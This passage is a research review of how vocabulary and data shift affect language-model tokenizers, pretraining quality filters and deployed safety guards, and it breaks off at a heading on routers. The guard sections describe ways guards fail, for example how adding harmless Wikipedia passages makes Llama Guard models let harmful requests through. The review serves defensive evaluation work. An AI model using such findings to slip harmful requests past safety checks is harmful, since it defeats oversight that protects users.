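Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for under-trained tokens in a wide range of open models. Their title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. They confirmed 49 such tokens in GPT-2 Medium and 67 in GPT-2 XL. GPT-J, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 200, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers built the tokenizer from the same collection they trained the model on, had 10. OLMo v1.7, which reused the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was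 trained on different text, had about 175.

These comparisons support the explanation that the tokenizer and the training data didn't match, but other factors matter too. Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B only 800, although both have a vocabulary of 256,000 entries. Across the models, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

All the models that Land and Bartolo tested use byte-pair encoding, the method behind GPT-2's vocabulary. It merges short tokens into longer ones but keeps the short ones, even if they are then rarely used. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "TheNitromeFan" and the fragment "TheNitrome". The tokenizer uses the longer token for nearly every occurrence of the fragment, so the fragment gets almost no training. A single unusual document can also add tokens. In the tokenizer of the programming model StarCoder2, several long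 tokens of placeholder Latin came from one file that illustrated how long a name can be in Java.

Counting how often each token occurred in training would find these tokens directly, but few developers publish their training data. Land and Bartolo used the model's weights instead:

1. They excluded tokens that ordinary text can't produce and incomplete pieces of characters, which their later prompts couldn't test.
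2. In most models, they measured the length of each token's input vector. Training changes this vector only when the token occurs in the input, except for weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights a little at each step. The vector of a token that never occurs therefore stays at its small starting value or shrinks towards zero.
3. Some models use one table for both input and output. The output side changes at every step, because the model learns to give a low probability to every token that is not the next one. Tokens that are never correct all move in a similar direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused, called the average u, and computed the cosine distance of every token's vector E from it: 1 − (E · u)/(‖E‖ ‖u‖). A distance near zero suggests an untrained token.
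4. They took the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious and prompted the model to repeat each one. A token counted as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

The method was checked on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. Its weight-based measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. A repetition test on all 49,575 suitable tokens found 191 that failed, and 175 of these were in the 2% that the measures had ranked as most likely to be undertrained. Testing only that 2% would therefore have found about 92% of the failing tokens with a fiftieth of the prompts. The method can still miss tokens that pass a repetition test but cause trouble in ordinary use.

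Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed to repeat many strings encoded as poorly trained tokens. Some produced a different string and then couldn't distinguish it from the original, and others produced repetitive output. The study tested generation and didn't measure how these tokens affect classification. But a classifier built on such a model would receive the same poorly trained vector and would still return one of its normal categories.

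The audit also found an exception to the rule that byte-level tokenizers never need an unknown token. StarCoder2's vocabulary lacks one of the bytes that occur in valid text. When a character contains that byte, the tokenizer substitutes its end-of-document marker.

### Counting the zeros

Shravan (2026) could count tokens directly because he had the whole training collection. His June report, *Reversible Foundations*, describes a 120-billion-parameter language model built with an emphasis on Indian languages and code. Its tokenizer has 131,072 entries, and the planned training collection contained about 1.12 trillion tokens. Shravan found that a large group of entries never occurred in the collection, although he gives no exact number.

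The untrained tokens fell into two groups, both of which the designers had deliberately included in the vocabulary but which did not appear in the training text. The first group was the native digits of Indian scripts such as Devanagari. The tokenizer had an entry for each digit, but the source texts used the digits 0 to 9 even in passages in Indian languages. The second group was tokens for tab indentation and Windows line endings in program code. An earlier cleaning step had removed these characters from the code.

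Shravan kept the vocabulary and changed the text so that the formerly unused tokens occurred in the collection. He replaced ordinary digits next to Indian script with native digits, about 4.7 million times in about 2,000 files. He also added code from sources where tabs and Windows line endings are common, such as operating system kernels and firmware.

The report doesn't test whether this repair helps the model handle native digits or tabs. It measures success by the model's loss on held-out text, without comparing versions before and after the repair. The replaced digits are somewhat artificial, since the writers of those passages had chosen the other digits. Shravan notes that the planned collection was larger than any single run used, so a token that occurs in the collection may still be missing from training. Counting the tokens in the text that the model actually processed would show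 whether it is.

This model computes each token's input vector from the token's bytes and their positions, using one projection shared by all tokens, so an unused token has no input vector of its own that stays near zero. The length test from *Fishing for Magikarp* would therefore probably miss unused tokens, but counting how often each token appears in the training data would find them before training begins.

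## Quality filters that choose a language model's training text

A language model may never learn a word because its developers filtered out the documents containing it. Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and use quality filters to keep the pages that most resemble a small reference collection of good text. There is good evidence that these filters can improve the finished model and that they remove some people's writing more often than others'. The evidence that this uneven removal is caused by words missing from the filter's training data is much weaker.

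### The DataComp-LM filter

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a test bed for filters. Experiments draw on the same pool of web text from before 2023, 240 trillion tokens in all, and train language models with a fixed recipe. Apart from chance, only the choice of documents can then make one model better than another of the same size. The team's own filter works in five steps:

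1. Fixed rules discard spam and other unusable pages, and another program discards near-duplicates.
2. The team collects about 200,000 positive examples from two sources: OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers for training chatbots, and high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for simple explanations.
3. It draws about 200,000 negative examples at random from web pages that have passed rules like those in step 1. Nobody has judged these pages to be bad, so some of them are probably very good.
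4. The program fastText learns to tell the two sets apart. Li and colleagues call the result a simple bigram classifier, which means that it uses pairs of neighbouring words.
5. The classifier scores every remaining document, and the team keeps the top 10%.

This filter raised the average score of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model over 22 tasks from 27.5 to 30.2, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Six other methods scored between 26.1 and 29.2. One of them used a language model to judge whether each document was helpful. It scored 28.6, lower than the word-based classifier, even though a language model is far more capable of understanding text.

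The positive examples made a large difference. The next results are for models of 7 billion parameters, and the last column gives the percentage correct on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each:

| Positive examples | Share kept | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
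| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| OpenHermes and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |

Switching to OpenWebText2 lowered the task average by 6.3 points, whereas doubling the share of text kept lowered it by 2.3. A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, an older dataset built with fixed rules and deduplication, scored 36.9. The filters modelled on Wikipedia or OpenWebText2 alone may therefore have been worse than no classifier, though RefinedWeb's developers used a different program to extract text from web pages.

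There is strong evidence for using a well-chosen filter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on the filtered text answered 64% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much training computation. Models trained on the filtered text were weaker at code and mathematics, and the team added separate collections of both to its final model's training data.

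Adding curated text doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the filtered text with Wikipedia, books, research papers and similar sources, a smaller model's average task score fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The same mixture improved models trained on three other web datasets. These averages cover general tasks, so they would hardly change if a model lost the vocabulary of a single profession.

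### What a new word does to the score

The effect of a word that appears in none of the 400,000 examples depends on fastText's settings. If the filter stores whole words and hashes word pairs, the new word has no vector, but the pairs that contain it still get hashed columns and add something close to noise. If the filter also uses sequences of letters, the new word gets a vector from its spelling. The term "bigram classifier" could describe either design. Because the filter is public, anyone could measure the effect by scoring a page before and after inserting an invented word.

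With either design, the filter has not learned to treat the new word itself as a sign of poor quality. The page mainly misses the higher score that a familiar technical term would have given it. A word that did occur in the examples can do more harm. If a trade term appears in the random web pages but never in the positive examples, the classifier learns to count it against a document. This probably happens to many specialist words, since the positive examples are instructions, answers and simple explanations. A filter can therefore discard a field's documents even when its vocabulary includes every word in them.

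A filter that keeps the top-scoring 10% of documents can also hide a shift in vocabulary, because it keeps the same share however much the language has changed. The shift therefore doesn't show up in the size of the training set. With a fixed score threshold, the share would fall if new text resembled the reference collection less.

Vocabulary shift may already be lowering the quality scores of newer web text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, compared web snapshots from different years and found that the more recent ones got lower quality scores. The newer text also contained more characters outside the basic English set, which may come from other languages or from emoji. The scores may have fallen because the web got worse or because the classifier's standard for good text became dated.

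### Whose pages the filters remove

To find out whose text filters remove, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (*AboutMe*, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have a page about their creator. They used these pages to identify each creator's interests, location and, for individuals, occupation or other social role. Then they ran ten filters on another page chosen at random from each site. Four of the filters were quality classifiers that differed only in their positive examples.

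The team looked at two cut-offs for each classifier, one that keeps only the top 10% of pages and one that removes only the bottom 10%. If a role made no difference, 10% of its pages would survive the strict cut-off and 10% would fail the lenient one. These are the most extreme roles for each classifier:

| Positive examples | Most often kept by the strict cut-off | Most often removed by the lenient cut-off |
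|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, and books | correspondents (38%) | home inspectors (33%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | game developers (43%) | home inspectors (31%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | correspondents (32%) | quilters (25%) |
| Wikipedia | laureates (35%) | wedding planners (21%) |

The pattern matches the topics in the reference collections. Wikipedia has a lot of text about science and entertainment, and the classifier trained on it kept 26% of pages from sites about research and universities. Reddit users link to a lot of news and software, and pages on those topics did well with the Reddit-based classifier. Lucy and colleagues also found that pages associated with less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. In their comparison, many topics had stronger effects than region, page length or type of creator, especially for the quality classifiers.

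One of their tests comes close to measuring the effect of vocabulary. They identified the words that are unusually common on each role's pages, then looked at the pages with more of these words than average. On those pages, roles that already scored well scored even better, while the lowest-scoring roles scored the same or worse. So specialist language can raise or lower a score, depending on how well the reference collection covers the field. But each classifier had learned from about 300 million tokens of good text and as many of ordinary web text, so most of these occupational words had probably occurred in training. The test is therefore better evidence about the effect of learned weights than about the effect of words missing from training.

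A filter's scores depend on its method as well as its reference text. Lucy and colleagues also tested a filter that keeps pages with a high probability under a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. Its average scores for the 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38 with the Wikipedia classifier's.

The other filters included four programs that decide whether a page is in English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some low-scoring pages did mix languages, but in others the programs mislabelled English passages that contained names of products, people or places outside the English-speaking world. These errors are the study's clearest sign that unfamiliar words affect the filters. The true effect may be larger, because the team had already excluded pages that one of these programs rated as unlikely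 to be English.

### African American Language

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many African Americans speak. It has its own grammar, in which "He be driving" means that he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic dialect classifier to look for AAL in 12 collections of training text. AAL made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, whose developers kept only highly educational pages.

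A cruder filter removes every document containing a word from a list of obscenities and similar terms. The web collection C4 exists in versions with and without this filter. According to the published counts, the filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that the dialect classifier had labelled AAL. It matches only words on its list, so these figures are not evidence about the effect of unseen words.

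Deas and colleagues then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, including the DataComp-LM filter, on equal numbers of AAL and White Mainstream English documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen filters scored the AAL documents lower on average. This is fairly consistent evidence of a disadvantage, but there are two problems with attributing it to dialect.

The dialect labels are unreliable. The experiment used documents that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, but when AAL speakers checked samples from C4, they found features of AAL in only about 30% of the documents above that threshold. Many documents labelled AAL were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The AAL documents in the filter experiment were about 35% shorter than the others, and Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all their model-based filters gave shorter pages lower scores.

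Two of the three exceptions were filters with Wikipedia among their positive examples. Wikipedia is mostly in White Mainstream English, so these filters would be unlikely exceptions if unfamiliar vocabulary were the main cause. Topic may explain the result. The Wikipedia classifier in *AboutMe* gave high scores to pages about music, so the Wikipedia-based filters may have given high scores to documents about rappers whatever their dialect.

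A second experiment used AAL from known sources: recorded conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest. Deas and colleagues point out that the transcripts probably lack the distinctive words of lyrics and social media, so unusual words may well lower the scores. The sources also differ in topic and profanity, among other things, which could explain the result too. Length can't explain the lower scores for lyrics, which were about seven times as long as the conversation excerpts.

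### What filtering does to the trained model

The clearest evidence about the generator comes from Longpre and colleagues, who trained 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected text. Their quality classifier used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as its model of good text. For toxicity, they used Perspective API. They then gave each model further training on labelled examples before testing it. The figures below are changes in question answering, in percent, compared with a model trained on the unfiltered version of C4:

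| Text removed | Share of text kept | Biomedical | Academic | Books | Average of all fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | 91% | +6.1 | +6.4 | −2.2 | +2.5 |
| Lowest quality | 73% | +1.8 | +1.0 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| Lowest quality | 46% | +1.7 | +0.8 | −6.7 | +0.7 |
| Highest quality | 73% | −2.2 | −2.7 | +2.1 | −3.1 |
| Most toxic | 61% | −2.5 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −2.7 |

Two of the filters each kept 73% of the text. Removing the worst-scoring documents raised the average by 1.2%, while removing the best-scoring ones lowered it by 3.1%. The quality score therefore carries useful information, and the benefit of filtering out low-scoring documents outweighs the loss of text.

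This classifier gives academic and biomedical text low scores, yet light filtering improved model performance most on questions from these fields. Longpre and colleagues measured the scores on the Pile, which contains research papers, but applied the filter to C4, which consists of web pages. They didn't test the effect of discarding the papers themselves, so the gains don't necessarily contradict the concern about specialist vocabulary. The gains in both fields also shrank as the filter became stricter, which could reflect the loss of specialist pages or of training text in general.

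Removing a whole source from the Pile did not always lower performance on questions in that source's field. Performance on biomedical questions fell by 5.8% without the biomedical papers from PubMed. Performance on academic questions rose by 2.2% without the academic papers, but fell by 5.9% without the general web pages. Those pages apparently cover many of the same topics, so a model can still answer questions about a field without its most specialised documents if other text about it remains.

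Filtering out more toxic text made the models generate less of it, but also made them worse at recognising toxicity, even after training on labelled examples of toxic text. The smaller training set is unlikely to be the reason, because quality filtering removed at least as much text and improved recognition by about 2%. Quality filtering also made the models generate more toxic text. Removing the least toxic documents instead produced the models that recognised toxicity best.

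This is strong evidence that a filter can leave a lasting gap in what a language model recognises. However, the filter removed a whole kind of text as well as its vocabulary, so a model trained on less abuse has seen fewer arguments, threats and replies to them as well as fewer insults.

The age of the training text had a similar effect. Scores fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between a model's original training text and the test text, even though every model received further training on the same labelled data. Later training can therefore only partly make up for missing text.

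### Filters carried to another language

Vocabulary changes most when a filter moves from one language to another. Few of the words on a French page would appear in the training data of a word-based filter trained on English. Newer filters avoid this problem by turning the document into a vector with a multilingual model, which gives "science" and the German "Wissenschaft" similar vectors.

Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained such a filter on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic examples and used it to select French web pages. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on the selected pages averaged 41.5% accuracy, compared with 40.9% with a filter trained on French and 39.5% with no filter. Different random draws of the filter's examples can shift French results by 0.8 points, so the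 Nordic filter was clearly better than no filter but not clearly better than the French one.

A filter trained on Spanish, Italian and other Romance languages, but not French, reached 40.6%. Its rankings of French pages correlated much less with the French filter's (0.71) than the Nordic filter's did (0.88). Turki and colleagues suggest that it had learned grammatical patterns that don't quite fit French. But it was also trained on a broader set of positive examples than the other two filters, which could explain the difference on its own.

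In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) trained a quality filter on the English examples behind the DataComp-LM filter, but replaced fastText with a multilingual model and a logistic regression. They used the new filter to select French, German and Chinese text, and report improvements of 2% to 4% for models trained on a single language.

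These successes show that a filter can handle a word well even if its own training examples don't contain it. The multilingual model had already learned French from other text, so French words were missing only from the training data of the small classifier on top. A word coined after the multilingual model was trained would be missing from the training data of both, and neither study tested that case. Turki and colleagues even removed examples containing the tokenizer's unknown token before training their filter.

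It is also unclear which features of the text the filters use. Turki and colleagues caution that their positive examples may share formatting across languages, such as the layout of Wikipedia text or of instructions with answers. A filter that relied on layout would transfer easily between languages, but it would also miss good text in other formats. Filters also can't add information that is missing from the text they select. In another experiment by Seto and colleagues, models trained on educational pages written in Chinese did better on Chinese exam questions than models trained on pages translated from English.

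### Isolating the unseen words

An experiment on unseen words would need to change whether the filter recognises the words in a document while keeping the document otherwise the same. Researchers could collect pages that use words coined after the filter's examples were written, then make two copies of each page. One copy would replace the new words with familiar ones, as Zheng and colleagues did for translation, and the other would replace them with old but rare words. Scoring all the versions against the same threshold would show how many pages the filter discards only because of the new words. This part requires no language model training and would take little compute.

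Researchers could measure the effect on a language model by training two models on equal amounts of text. They would select pages for the first using the filter's scores for the original pages, and for the second using its scores for copies in which familiar words replace the new ones. Both models would train on the original wording, so the filter's trouble with the new words would be the only systematic difference. The test should include questions that depend on those words, because a general benchmark would probably miss the effect.

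The DataComp-LM test bed makes this practical. Its smallest model, with 412 million parameters, takes about 26 hours to train on one Nvidia H100, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model takes about 240 hours. The larger model is the safer choice. Longpre and colleagues found that the age of the training text had almost no effect on models with 20 million parameters but a clear effect at 1.5 billion, so a very small model might not learn enough rare words to show what the filter removed.

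## Safety filters and model routers in deployed systems

Guard models, which block unsafe text, and routers, which choose the language model that answers, act on every request to a deployed system. Both can lose a lot of accuracy when deployment text differs from training text. For most of the losses that researchers have measured, another explanation fits at least as well as unfamiliar words, even though slang or medical terms are often the most visible difference between training and deployment text.

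### Retrieved documents next to the request

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents related to a request and adds them to the prompt. A guard that receives this combined prompt has to judge the request along with other people's text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how often adding documents changes the guard's verdict. The tests used three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's series of guard models, and two sizes of GPT-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model prompted to act as a guard.

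Each guard classified 6,795 harmful requests twice, once alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages on related subjects. The request was equally harmful both times, so the verdict should have stayed the same. It changed in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the guard, and in 10.9% on average. On average, 72% of the changes were from a correct verdict to a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with changes in 24% of cases, 90% of them from correct to wrong. Of every 100 harmful requests, it let through about 22 that it had blocked without the passages and blocked about two that it had let through.

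The guards were somewhat more stable when they checked answers instead of requests. On 54,179 answers from eight language models, verdicts changed in 5% to 15% of cases, with an average of 8.4%. These answers had no safety labels, so the team checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% of the changes were for the worse. The share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, but these two figures are rough because each is based on only 30 verdicts.

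This can happen without any new words. The request is the same in both versions, and the added passages are encyclopedia text, of a kind that was almost certainly in these models' pretraining data. An OOV count would show nothing unusual. The vocabulary does shift in the broad sense, because encyclopedic words become much more frequent, but none of them are new to the guard. This is a covariate shift without any unknown input, because the context of the request has changed.

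The researchers tested guards on 1,569 harmless requests that sound dangerous, which guards often block by mistake. The passages changed about 14% of the verdicts, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. Harmless text therefore seems to push verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the request is harmful, which corrects false alarms but also makes guards miss harmful requests. The researchers suggest that guards may associate informational writing with safe content.

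A single passage changed many verdicts, and adding up to nine more raised the number only a little. The team concludes that length is probably not the main cause. But every passage has at least 1,000 characters, so the first one already makes a typical request several times longer. Adding one short sentence would have been a better test of length. The number of passages did affect whether verdicts changed for better or worse. For Llama Guard 4, the share of changes that were for the worse rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

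The presence of the passages mattered more than their subject. When the team replaced them with random Wikipedia passages, three of the five guards changed fewer verdicts on requests and the other two changed more. The team didn't report how often a verdict changes when someone only rewords the request, so some of the 10.9% may be general instability.

Two attempted fixes did little. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five guards on requests and for all five on answers. However, for four of the five guards on requests, a larger share of the remaining changes was for the worse. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer reduced changes by only about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on answers. The smaller GPT-oss used up its token limit in about 20% of cases and gave no verdict, which an operator can at least detect. Running the guard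 before adding the documents avoids the effect on requests but leaves the documents unchecked.

### Topics missing from the training data

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) tested a guard called LEG on topics absent from its training data. LEG builds on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and also marks the words that explain its decision. They trained it on WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts with a topic label on each unsafe prompt. They then trained it again after removing all prompts on four randomly chosen topics.

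The guard's F1 score changed little in three of the four categories. It stayed at 98.9 for disinformation, fell from 89.9 to 88.9 for fraud, and rose from 98.7 to 100 for violence. For copyright violations, it fell from 87.3 to 62.2.

The guard's recall on copyright violations fell further than its F1 score. Only unsafe prompts have a topic label, so the test set for a topic should contain no safe prompts that the guard could wrongly flag. Precision is then 100%, and F1 = 2r/(1 + r), where r is recall. If so, the guard caught 77% of copyright violations after full training and only 45% when the topic was left out. Both scores fit a test set of 31 prompts, of which the guard caught 24 after full training and 14 without the topic. The changes for fraud and violence would come to only one or two prompts each, so the experiment is small.

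Removing a topic from the training data doesn't remove its words. Prompts about hate speech still contain violent language, and a second topic about misinformation remained. DeBERTa had also learned the words in pretraining. None of the remaining topics is as closely related to copyright, and a request for the full text of a novel may contain no alarming words. The guard could probably interpret these prompts, but its training data didn't label any such requests as unsafe.

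Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG doesn't depend on memorised words for particular topics, but another of their tests shows that it depends heavily on a few words in each prompt. They masked the words LEG had most confidently marked as unsafe, then classified the prompt again. The F1 scores below are for the largest version (304 million parameters), trained and tested on the same collection each time. AEGIS2.0 and ToxicChat are two other collections of prompts.

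| Collection | Nothing masked | One word masked | Three words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 37.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 77.7 |
| ToxicChat | 79.8 | 70.9 | 56.8 |

This is the closest these guard studies come to measuring the effect of an unreadable word. If a guard got no information from a new slang term that replaced the most important word in a prompt, it could lose about 22 points on prompts like those in AEGIS2.0 but only 4 on those in WildGuardMix. The true loss would probably be smaller, because the test removes the most important words first and a new word's fragments may give the guard a clue. A person might also be unable to tell whether "How do I [mask] someone?" is dangerous, whereas a new word keeps its meaning for the people who use it.

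### Guards moved between collections

The same study also tested each guard on the two collections it had not trained on. The next table gives the largest version's scores. The loss is the difference between each score and that of a guard trained on the test prompts' own collection. The last column gives the percentage of test prompts whose word overlap with their most similar training prompt is below 0.3. Islam and Surdeanu calculated this overlap by dividing the number of distinct words the two prompts share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring very common words.

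| Test prompts | Training prompts | F1 | Loss | Little overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 81.6 | 6.0 | 58 |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 78.0 | 9.5 | 89 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 79.0 | 8.7 | 93 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 67.5 | 20.2 | 99 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 70.0 | 8.6 | 79 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 61.7 | 16.9 | 79 |

Loss is smallest for the pair with the most overlap and largest for the pair with the least, as we would expect if vocabulary shift caused it. Across all six pairs, the correlation between lower overlap and greater loss is 0.57, but six pairs are too few to rely on. The last two rows also count against a simple explanation, because their overlap is nearly the same, yet the guard trained on WildGuardMix lost twice as much as the one trained on AEGIS2.0.

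The overlap ratio also differs from an OOV rate, because a prompt can consist entirely of words from the training data without resembling any single training prompt. The ratio tends to rise as the training collection grows, because each test prompt has more chances of a close match.

Differences in what counts as unsafe, and how often it occurs, could explain much of the loss. Fewer than 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe, so a guard that flags too readily gets a low F1 score there. The 86-million-parameter version of LEG had this problem even after training on ToxicChat. It caught 89.5% of the unsafe prompts, but only 54.1% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe, for an F1 score of 67.4. Choosing a better threshold on separate data raised the score to 75. That gain, which required no new vocabulary, is about as large as some of the losses in the table.

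Guards also misclassify prompts whose words are common in their training data. XSTest, a set of test prompts, includes harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words, such as how to kill a Python process. The largest LEG wrongly flagged 22.0% of the harmless prompts when trained on AEGIS2.0, 11.2% when trained on ToxicChat, and 1.6% when trained on WildGuardMix. "Kill" is hardly a rare word in any of these collections, but they probably differ in how often their prompts use such words harmlessly.

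### Different rules in different domains

A company may use one general guard for a social network, a bank and a programming assistant. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guards on eight such domains. They collected more than 150 safety policies, extracted over 1,000 rules from them, and had language models write texts that break each rule and similar texts that respect it. Some of the F1 scores were:

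| Guard | Messaging | EU AI Act | GDPR | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 46.7 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 67.9 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
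| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Half the texts in this benchmark are unsafe, so flagging everything would give an F1 score of 66.7, and a coin toss would give about 50. Even the best score on the EU AI Act, 67.9 from IBM's Granite Guardian, is therefore poor. The small Llama Guard 3 scores steadily across domains, but always close to a coin toss. Its higher average than the larger Llama Guard 3 (48.5 against 42.3) is therefore weak evidence for Kang and colleagues' suggestion that small guards can be better.

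Results from the Llama Guard series suggest that the low scores come from how a guard defines unsafe content rather than from legal and financial terms. Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2% of the texts that break rules based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, while Llama Guard 4, a later and larger Meta model, caught 3.4%. The later model is unlikely to handle legal vocabulary worse. More plausibly, Meta changed what the guard treats as unsafe, and texts about unlawful data processing no longer matched its categories.

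On texts based on Instagram's rules, the average score across all guards was 71.5 for hate speech but only 27.3 for misrepresenting one's identity. Pretending to be somebody else takes no special vocabulary, and much of the text may look like ordinary conversation. A new rule that makes familiar text unsafe causes a concept shift, because the label changes while the words stay the same.

The benchmark can't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because each domain has its own rules as well as its own terms. Researchers could isolate that effect by keeping one rule, such as a ban on sharing private data, and rewriting the same violation in the language of a hospital, a bank and a school.

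Extra text can also help a guard. In the code domain, 12 of the 14 guards that scored high enough to compare did better on whole conversations than on single statements or instructions, as did 13 of 14 in cybersecurity. The user's intent becomes clearer during these conversations, whereas the Wikipedia passages in the earlier experiment had no bearing on whether a request was harmful.

### Training on model-written examples

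Operators who need a safety filter to enforce their own rules often have many harmless requests in their logs but few that break the rules. They can ask a language model to write more rule-breaking examples, but then the filter trains on model-written text and has to classify text written by users.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, built guards this way for two internal systems at JPMorgan Chase. One blocks off-topic questions to a chatbot that covers a cash management product. Its examples were 250 real, harmless queries and 250 model-written, off-topic ones. The other protects a search engine for financial reports from prompt injection, which is text meant to override the language model's instructions. Its examples were 500 real queries and 500 model-written ones.

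A model wrote all the unsafe training examples and people wrote all the safe ones, so a guard could get perfect scores in training by recognising a model's writing style and ignoring the content. Such a guard would let everything through in deployment, where every query comes from a person.

Lakara and colleagues tried to make model-written queries harder to tell apart from real ones. One language model wrote the unsafe queries, and a second tried to pick out the model-written query from a pair and gave its reasons. A third model used these reasons to improve the writer's instructions. When the second model's instructions were also revised this way, it drifted from separating real and model-written text to separating safe and harmful text, which gives the same answers in this data. The team therefore kept the second model's instructions fixed.

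The finished guards were tested only on real queries that people had labelled. The off-topic guard, a version of Google's small model Gemma 3, reached a macro-F1 of 0.66 and an accuracy of 76%. Letting every query through would have been 77% accurate, since 154 of the 200 test queries were harmless. The two scores imply that the guard caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly blocked about 24 harmless ones.

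When the team trained the same model on queries written in one pass, without the feedback process, macro-F1 was 0.45 and accuracy 73%, so this guard must have caught only about two of the 46 off-topic queries. It may have mostly learned to recognise model-written text, or the rule may be hard to apply without good examples. The second explanation would also fit GPT-5.2, which was given a written instruction but no training examples, scored almost the same and missed nearly all of the off-topic queries. The improvement in macro-F1 from 0.45 to 0.66 supports the idea that realistic examples help, but it doesn't show that style was the reason.

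The prompt injection guard reached a macro-F1 of 0.92 on real queries, compared with 0.86 after training on one-pass examples. Model-written training data can work well for some tasks. Lakara and colleagues give no scores on model-written queries, so we can't tell how much accuracy either guard lost in moving to real ones.

In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) scored both kinds of text, but their aim was to recognise urgent messages to an assistant for cancer patients. They started from 79,658 Czech search queries on a cancer centre's website. Two oncologists graded 200 queries, 90 real and 110 model-written, from 0 to 2 for medical urgency, psychological urgency and the sensitivity of the topic.

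The team measured agreement with the oncologists by quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two open-weight language models scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the model-written queries but only between 0.64 and 0.89 on the real ones. A developer who tested them only on model-written queries would have overestimated their agreement with the oncologists on real queries.

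These language models had not been trained on the team's model-written queries, so this gap comes from the test data. Unfamiliar words could contribute, since patients may use abbreviations or misspell drug names, but a simpler explanation is how the team made the queries. A language model wrote each query to fit a particular grade, and the team accepted it only if another model confirmed that grade. This removed the queries on which models would disagree. The real queries were also hard for people to grade, and the two oncologists' agreement with each other on medical urgency was only 0.78.

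The team's own classifier showed no such gap. It uses a pretrained model to turn each query into a vector, then measures how far the vector points in a direction that represents urgency. Řeháček and colleagues found this direction by averaging the differences between the vectors of urgent queries and calm ones, mostly on the same topic. For medical urgency, the classifier's agreement with the oncologists was 0.63 on model-written queries and 0.65 on real ones, even though its urgent training queries were model-written. The score on real queries may be slightly too high, because the team used those same queries to choose the best of several versions.

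The team had little choice about using model-written text, because the selected real queries included only 28 medical emergencies and two with suicidal intent, and the team kept all 30 for evaluation. Even among the 400 evaluation queries, about 65% of the medical emergencies and 97% of the queries with suicidal intent were model-written. There is therefore the least evidence about how real users word the messages that matter most.

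### A router on medical questions

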